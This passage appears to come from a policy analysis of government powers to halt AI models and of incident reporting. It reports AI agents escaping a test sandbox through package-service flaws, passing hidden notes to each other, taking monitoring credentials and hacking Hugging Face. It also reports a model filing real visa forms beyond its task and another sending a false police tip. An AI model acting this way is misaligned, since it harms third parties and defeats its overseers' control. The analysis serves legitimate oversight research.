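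Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office, after consulting the board, evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance when the documents are not enough to establish it. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation, including members of the panel, and can demand access to the model and its source code.

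Under Article 93, the Commission can respond to the results by asking a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but it is effectively an order because a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. This is odd, because one would expect the harsher measure to need more evidence. In practice, EU courts would probably impose the missing condition, because they require official measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawing a model was proportionate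 if it hadn't evaluated the model first.

Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights that EU law already gives manufacturers of other products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a measure, the Commission can also open a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. The company can sue in the EU's courts, but suing doesn't automatically suspend the measure.

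Under the Act, companies' duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, including fines, began a year later. The Commission therefore could not have suspended Fable 5 when Lutnick did, in June 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers in the four months since. People would have noticed the withdrawal of a leading model, but a demand for documents or a structured dialogue could easily have stayed private.

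The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and this gap matters for the incidents of 2026. If an unreleased model breaks out of a laboratory's sandbox, the Commission has no product to withdraw. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion ends once the model reaches outside systems, but restricting sales would still be a poor remedy because the model is not yet on sale.

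### What Executive Order 14409 does and does not forbid

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

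The order states that nothing in its section on releasing frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later section leaves intact whatever authority other laws give to agencies. Commerce's export powers come from the 2018 Act, so the order did not grant or remove Lutnick's power. People have read the disclaimer as a broader promise that Washington would not license AI, which makes Lutnick's demand for a licence look like a reversal. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer to sue.

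Politically, this was a reversal, because a company that read the order in early June would have expected a voluntary system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that they consider how the Anthropic suspension may affect companies' willingness to comply with the broader policy. It also notes that the voluntary review will miss models whose developers decline to take part. The order gives the government no power to halt a model. If a developer let the NSA test its model, was told it was dangerous and released it anyway, the government would need some other legal authority to stop it.

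### The bills in Congress

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, put forward in July. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would decide whether a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, from suspending one account to shutting down the model.

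Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident:

- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario").

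The last of these could cover very minor events, such as an agent changing a safety setting without permission to finish a routine task. Only the word "proportionate" would then stop a Secretary from shutting down the whole model. The damage test, by contrast, has such a high threshold that by the time anyone has counted $100 million in losses, a halt may prevent very little harm.

The bill also fits the incidents of 2026 poorly. It would probably not have authorised the Fable 5 suspension, since a jailbreak by itself is not one of the four events. More surprisingly, it may not cover escapes during testing. According to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), Lieu and Moran proposed it days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share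 AI models and code. Yet the definition covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) has to take place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent got out. But "other structured testing" has no such limit, so the exclusion might still apply. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters may not have had that case in mind.

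The same problem arises because the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and a model still in testing has earned nothing. CISA could change the definitions by rule, and would have to if Congress wants the power to cover models that escape from laboratories.

An order would take effect immediately. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could therefore wait up to a week for a reply while its model stayed off. It would have 60 days from the order to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for that court to rule. The order would have no expiry date. The Secretary would not have to obtain an independent evaluation before issuing the order,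 and would have to explain the decision to Congress, but with no deadline.

After notice and a hearing, a company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, that is nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the technology. A company that earns $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay if it thought the order was wrong. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, a threat that would matter more to the largest developers than the fine.

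Another House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is at an earlier stage. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline on 19 November that includes targeted emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a trade blog, objects that "serious and immediate danger" is a standard based on judgement rather than measurement. Whoever holds the power would have to decide under pressure what evidence meets it.

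Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An October report by The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, said that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. It also looks weaker than the framework Anthropic proposed in June, which Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Under that framework, a failed test would have been enough for the government to block or reverse a model's deployment, without having to persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent.

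### California and Britain

California already has a law on frontier models, SB 53. The summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists duties to publish and report, backed by civil penalties, but no power to shut anything down. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for adding a shutdown power. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that companies should have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state should have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also says the state should be able to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

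The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story. Giving the developer the first chance to act is sensible because it can nearly always act before officials can. But the law would have to define refusal, as the dispute over Anthropic's 90-minute deadline shows. If a statute lets officials set any deadline, they can choose one the company can't meet and treat the missed deadline as a refusal.

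The panel paid more attention than Congress has to who finds the facts. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence. The panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies rather than letting them hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that this matters because auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues.

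None of this is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A California order would have effects far outside the state, because several leading developers are based there and would probably stop serving the model everywhere. Congress may act first, and both Anthropic's bill and a June blueprint from OpenAI would override some state AI laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before a federal system works, there could be a period with neither state laws nor a working federal system.

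British ministers have no power designed to halt an AI model. In an extreme case they could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers did not use this power even for COVID-19. A minister worried about a jailbreak would almost certainly have to ask the developer to act.

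### Who should hold the power

These laws and bills differ on who should make the final decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Who should decide probably depends on whether the model is already in use.

There is a good case for letting the evaluator block a model before release. If the body that tests a model can also keep it off the market, no one can suppress the result before it reaches a decision-maker, and a minister can't let a failing model through to help a developer or stop a passing one out of hostility. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan observes that the strength of this safeguard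 depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. Khan also doubts that the government needs a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and it could perhaps do the work itself, faster and more independently.

Evaluators have no special knowledge of the harm a halt would cause, but this matters less before release because no hospital or payroll company depends on the model yet. Most of the harm from waiting falls on the developer, though some falls on people who would have used the model for defence.

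Once millions of people use the model, the disruption from a halt matters far more, which is a reason to have an accountable official decide on expert advice. The EU's law and the AI Kill Switch Act both follow this design. An official can also act within hours and take account of intelligence that evaluators may never see. The weakness of both versions is that the official can ignore the experts. The Kill Switch Act does not require the Secretary to consult an independent evaluator. Under the EU's law, the Commission will at least have a reasoned alert on file if the scientific panel sends one. Legislators could strengthen the EU's version with a small change, by making the Commission publish its reasons whenever it decides not to act.

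Anthropic's history with the Pentagon is the best argument for involving a court. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, a federal judge found that the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company was likely unlawful retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. An official can use secret evidence to conceal a grudge, but a judge who must approve an order to halt a model beforehand can ask to see that evidence. In the Fable 5 case, that requirement would have forced someone in the administration to put the evidence in writing.

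Courts can act quickly, despite the common objection that they are slow. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it, sometimes without hearing the other side. Such a one-sided order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it, a time limit that the Kill Switch Act lacks.

The standard of proof is a more serious problem. In the earlier hypothetical hospital-records attack, suspending the model made sense once the chance of real danger passed about 7 percent. A judge who took "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean that catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse an order at 10 percent and even at 40 percent. The expected costs of those refusals would be $100 million and $1 billion, respectively. A statute could avoid this by requiring the court to weigh the likelihood of harm against its size, much as judges already balance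 the harms on each side when considering an injunction. Anthropic's phrase seems to favor the stricter reading, although a sympathetic judge might accept a small chance of an enormous loss as a "risk".

In a fourth design, officials and developers agree in advance which events will trigger a halt, and machines carry it out. Refineries and chemical plants already have systems that stop a process when they detect dangerous conditions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An automatic halt is fast, but its greater advantage may be fairness, because people who write the rule before an incident don't know whose model it will stop, and nobody can lobby an automatic trigger during one.

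False alarms limit how much an automatic trigger should be allowed to stop. Suppose a monitor checks a million agent runs a day, of which one is dangerous. It catches 95 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. Even a monitor this accurate would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Halting only the flagged runs would cause little disruption, but halting the whole service each time would close it about every 15 minutes. An automatic trigger also can't halt a model for exceeding a loss-of-control score, because, as Khan notes, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Clearly observable events make better triggers, such as an agent under test reaching an outside system or a shutdown command failing.

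A sound law could therefore use all four. Automatic triggers would stop single runs and accounts, and evaluators could block models before release. An official could suspend a model already in use, but only for a few days. A court would have to approve any extension, based on a written technical finding. Under a 72-hour limit, Lutnick would have needed a judge's approval by Monday evening to keep Fable 5 suspended.

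### Carrying out an order

The Fable 5 order was easy to carry out because Anthropic was willing to comply and customers reached the models through a service it controlled.

An order to halt a model is harder to carry out when someone other than the developer runs it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial use and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the machines, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the firm if it earns less than $500 million from the technology, and the bill probably does not cover the company that owns the building.

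Colgan and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. The developer or cloud provider can disconnect a system voluntarily, or the developer can shut down the model. If neither happens, the data centre's operator can shut down the facility, but the operator may be unwilling or impossible to reach, and getting a court order takes time. Cutting the network connections means dealing with many private companies under legal powers that are unsuitable, untested or both. The last step is to cut the electricity.

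The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could cut power to a data centre both quickly and lawfully. They might not know which building to cut off. Data centres also have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The paper argues that if private firms will not act, going to court is the realistic option, and cutting grid power is a weak fallback at best. This conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system. The paper acknowledges that in a catastrophe on the scale of a war, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

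*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a compatible view from the technical side. It explains that there are possible switches at every level, from the chips to the software and the network, and that a different organisation may control each one. Every level has narrow and broad options. Disconnecting one chip affects very little, while disconnecting a data centre cuts off everyone else who uses it. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment unnoticed may require several broader measures at once, coordinated by people at several companies.

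Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever issues an order may need to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. These are mostly questions of fact, and the technical diagnosis should answer them alongside the cause and the recurrence rate, because an official who knows why a model misbehaved can't do much without knowing how to reach the company running it.

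Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. The criticism is largely fair, though the Kill Switch Act does better than most. It would require large developers to keep a working ability to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and CISA would have to check that a company had obeyed an order. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require a way of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. California's panel would require developers to show that they can shut their models down.

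A demonstration that a developer can shut off its model should include the model's customers. The developer can prove in an afternoon that its switch works, but only a drill with a customer, such as a hospital, would show whether that customer's backup is ready when the model is shut off. Without such a drill, an official deciding whether to order a real shutdown would have to guess at much of the disruption it would cause.

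## Reporting to government and warning other laboratories

Officials cannot use any of these powers until someone tells them about an incident. In the United States, the developer mostly decides whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

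### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a service that fetches and stores copies of public software packages. From 8 July they exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

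Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that it did not know which model powered them. It had told law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research network, and staff began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found one of OpenAI's network addresses in its own investigation. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's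 models were probably involved, and it told the public on 21 July.

Each company held part of the evidence. If the companies had compared credentials and network addresses on 17 July, they might have found the connection up to three days sooner, while the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network.

Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. The same day, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. The public got the details slowly and unevenly. Fortune (2026) contrasted the 23-page report that Hugging Face released in late July with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its original post. In those bullet points, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used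 accounts on four other services during the incident.

Other laboratories soon made their own disclosures. Anthropic announced its three break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's post. Meta followed in the first week of August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

### Whether an earlier warning would have helped

OpenAI could have raised the alarm weeks before the breach. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and others began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June the monitoring tool flagged an agent probing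 the research network. The on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had internet access again the next day.

A warning to other laboratories on 5 July would have come six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It would probably have prompted some useful checks, since Anthropic found its own incidents so soon after OpenAI's disclosure. At least one of those incidents dated from June, so an earlier search could have found it sooner. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone at the company or its contractor Irregular noticed anomalous activity in the test environments before 23 July. According to the letter, members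 of Congress first asked this on 10 August and Anthropic did not answer. If Anthropic already had signs of its own incidents, a warning from OpenAI would have added less.

However, warnings have limits. AISI's agents approached a real maintainer a week after OpenAI's public disclosure, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in from January.

OpenAI also had an internal problem that no duty to warn others would have fixed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they could hardly have warned anyone else about it. OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, and it plans to settle who decides on pausing a test and notifying affected parties. Without such rules, a company can comply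 with a reporting law and still report late, because the people responsible for reporting do not know what happened.

### What to tell other laboratories

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body. Developers control most information sharing, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the account of its initial response, OpenAI describes notifying Hugging Face and other affected companies but mentions no private warning to rivals before the public post.

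*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which calls for a 24-hour reporting deadline, would give the government a larger role. An agency that learned of an incident at one company could require all relevant AI providers to strengthen their security. This could reach small laboratories that receive no warnings through industry groups. But an agency that misjudged the danger could impose costs on the whole industry.

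Before anyone warns other laboratories, experts need to judge whether the fault affects other models. In the Hugging Face case there was good reason to think it did, because GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced part of the attack and agents running yet another internal model later picked up tools that earlier agents had left behind. The test conditions were probably common elsewhere too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Another laboratory could act on that finding immediately by reading the transcripts of its own unsolved tasks first.

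Experts also have to identify the details that would help an attacker, such as working exploit code, unpatched flaws and credentials that still work. Other laboratories seldom need these details to search their own records, but they do need to know that agents on long, difficult tasks used a package service to reach the internet and leave notes for one another.

The earlier threshold formula shows why this selection matters. In an invented case, searching their records would cost five laboratories $5 million in total. If one of them has the same fault, a break-in would cost $200 million, and the warning would avert half of that loss. Sending the warning is then worthwhile if the chance of a shared fault is above 5 percent. Including the exploit code would raise the share averted to 55 percent but add $45 million in expected harm from leaks, which raises the threshold to about 45 percent.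 Officials can therefore send a limited warning on quite weak evidence, but should require much stronger evidence before they pass on the code.

Hugging Face needed more detail than a rival laboratory did, including which credentials were stolen, when the intrusion took place and which flaws its own servers had. An official would also want to know which models took part, who else the agents had reached, whether they still had access and how confident the investigators were. Ordinary users mainly needed to know whether the attack was over and whether to replace their tokens.

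Technical experts can sort information this way, but officials must weigh other interests before releasing it:

- **Trade secrets.** An explanation of a model's conduct may reveal how the company trained it, and federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime. OpenAI's August report suggests a compromise. It links the breach to a training run in which complex cheating became more common, but does not give the full training recipe.
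- **Competition law.** Rivals may generally exchange technical information about a threat, as US antitrust agencies said in 2014 about cybersecurity. An agreement to delay their next models would be much riskier. A 2015 statute also exempted the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, but Congress let it lapse in autumn 2025 before reviving it temporarily. An attack technique would probably qualify as an indicator, whereas a model's general tendency to cheat might not.
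- **Alarm.** A vague announcement that an AI has escaped may frighten people who are in no danger. Hugging Face reduced this risk by saying what it had found, what it did not yet know and what users should do.
- **An open investigation.** Police may want silence so that a suspect does not destroy evidence. On 16 July Hugging Face could not rule out a human attacker, so publishing carried some risk. It still seems to have been the right choice, because users could not protect their accounts without knowing about the breach.

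### Whether developers' accounts steer regulators

For five weeks, Congress and the public had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of what had gone wrong. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), the law professor Kate Klonick says she thinks such accounts push regulators towards the wrong remedies. She writes, "The apology doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI's post portrayed models so capable and determined that they broke out of containment, rather than a company that ran a dangerous test with inadequate controls. OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which offers its models to defenders, and Klonick calls this a sales funnel.

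Klonick worries that lawmakers who accept OpenAI's description of the breach will choose a remedy for an overpowerful machine, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, and then find it hard to replace. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal testing. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach.

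In its original post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" and did not mention the warning signs of May and June. The August report describes shared credentials, an alert that did not stop the test, and a decision to restart testing two days after a serious compromise. A legislator who read only the July post would have had little reason to ask about any of these.

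Klonick goes too far when she writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which takes skill. OpenAI's post also can't have inspired the whole Kill Switch Act, since the draft is older than the post. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which was not a direct response to Klonick, the security expert Bruce Schneier also says that OpenAI turned a major security failure into publicity. But he thinks the implications are real and extend well beyond one company. He argues that modern models can do what people ask in ways that nobody expected or wanted. If he is right, better security is necessary but will not be enough.

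Giving officials a second account early is the practical answer to Klonick's concern. METR and Redwood Research published their own study of the models' behaviour, but on the same day as OpenAI's report. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee were still writing to OpenAI's chief executive for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

### The visa forms and the Super Intelligence Force

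Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* found that the White House's new framework for advanced models included no process for companies to report incidents publicly before release. The White House presented the framework to selected companies in early August but did not let them photograph it, so they had to work largely from memory. Congress had not passed a law on incident reporting either. In June, Anthropic had promised the Commerce Department that it would report malicious activity and significant jailbreaks, but an agent that oversteps its limits unprompted does not clearly count as either.

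The administration took a firmer position in October, after a much less harmful incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

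The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

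For "immediately" to be a workable rule, Michael's process will have to define what counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins, who receives the report and what happens to a company that does not report. It may also need a statute, since a White House demand does not by itself create a penalty. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February, so the company might reasonably hesitate to send it a frank account of its own mistakes. Reports could instead go to a civilian agency such as CISA, which could pass on whatever the military needed to know.

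Notice came much later in another incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so an order to disclose immediately would have shortened it by days at most.

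Hoefer notes that a candid report can also hurt the company that writes it, because a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from it what engineers knew and when. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. AI developers could have similar protection for reporting near-misses, but it should not extend to concealing an incident from a victim.

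### The October practices and the victims

On 16 October, a day after the task force gave Michael his assignment, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary guidance that also defined control incidents. It contains ten practices in five stages. The Hugging Face breach happened before the guidance was published, but it shows the purpose of each practice.

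| Stage | Practice | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls | Many test environments shared one Artifactory credential |
| Prepare | 2. Build readiness to respond | OpenAI began writing triggers for escalating such behaviour after the breach |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | A tool flagged the agents' probing on 27 June |
| Detect | 4. Test and secure the monitors | Agents obtained credentials for part of the monitoring tool on 19 July |
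| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence | OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage on 5 July |
| Respond | 6. Shut down undesired activity | On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI told Hugging Face a week after the intrusion ended |
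| Report | 9. Notify government | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Hugging Face published on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July |

The seventh practice might have prevented the breach, since OpenAI restarted its tests before it had closed every route to the internet. Johnson reported that the guidance also calls for senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. The reporting practices would have helped less, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of the alert. Under the guidance, developers can report near-misses as well as incidents to the three agencies, one of which could notice that several laboratories had the same problem.

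In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair. The practices do tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and victims cannot enforce voluntary advice. Hugging Face had to detect the attack, remove the intruder and rebuild its systems before it knew whom to ask for the logs.

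When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, because attack code looks much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Few people had planned for this problem. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. Developers could agree to give a verified victim suitable access within hours, along with the relevant logs and a named engineer to call. Klonick is right that OpenAI gained a customer by offering access afterwards, but a victim would benefit from having that help on the first day.

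### Deadlines in California, New York and Europe

Three laws already set binding duties to report AI incidents, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | Would it cover a breach like Hugging Face's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
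| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it occurred | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Arguably |

The EU sets more precise reporting deadlines in its voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Meta declined.

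Axios reported that the state laws did not capture what happened at Hugging Face. That is because California's definition covers a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. A lawyer could argue that the hidden message boards qualified. New York's amended law follows California's definition closely. In Europe, the exclusion for research and testing probably exempts the unreleased model that led the attack. The argument for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker because it was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with reduced safeguards.

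Even if all three laws had applied, their deadlines would have made little difference once OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July. New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the European code's 25 July and California's 4 August, and OpenAI had already told the public by then.

The difference between the deadlines would have mattered if the reporting period had started on 5 July, when responders found that Artifactory had been compromised. A 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July, the day agents got back onto the internet and three days before they broke into Hugging Face. A law that covered serious internal breaches and near-misses could therefore have given officials time to ask why OpenAI was testing again. They would have needed staff who could read the report, recognise the danger and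 reach OpenAI within those three days.

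## Notifying the maintainers of affected software

OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which many other companies also use. Only JFrog, which makes Artifactory, could fix the flaws for all of them. By 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, JFrog had released a new version and credited OpenAI in the release notes with finding eight flaws, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026).

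Companies routinely give maintainers the technical details of flaws without asking a minister. But Xiyue's timetable has officials decide on the second day whether maintainers receive those details. For most flaws, that is too late, and officials are the wrong people to make the decision.

### The usual routine

The usual process for notifying maintainers is called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds an apparent flaw first confirms it, usually by reproducing it on a separate copy of the software. They then privately tell the maintainer how to reproduce it and ideally suggest a fix. The maintainer checks the report, then writes, tests and releases a fix. The flaw is published last, normally with an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers each flaw so that users can tell whether they have installed the right update.

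A publication deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring reports. Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, allows 90 days. Anthropic allows 90 days plus an optional 45, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026). The security company SecPod adds that people at Anthropic review each finding before it is sent, and that Anthropic's policy covers maintainers who do not reply and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Finders usually allow much less time for flaws that are already being exploited, because secrecy then mostly protects the attackers.

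When the finder cannot reach the maintainer, or one flaw affects dozens of products, a coordinator can track down the right people, pass on the details and arrange a common publication date. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes after 45 days. Coordination can be a large job. After hackers began exploiting Log4j, a widely used logging tool, in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop.

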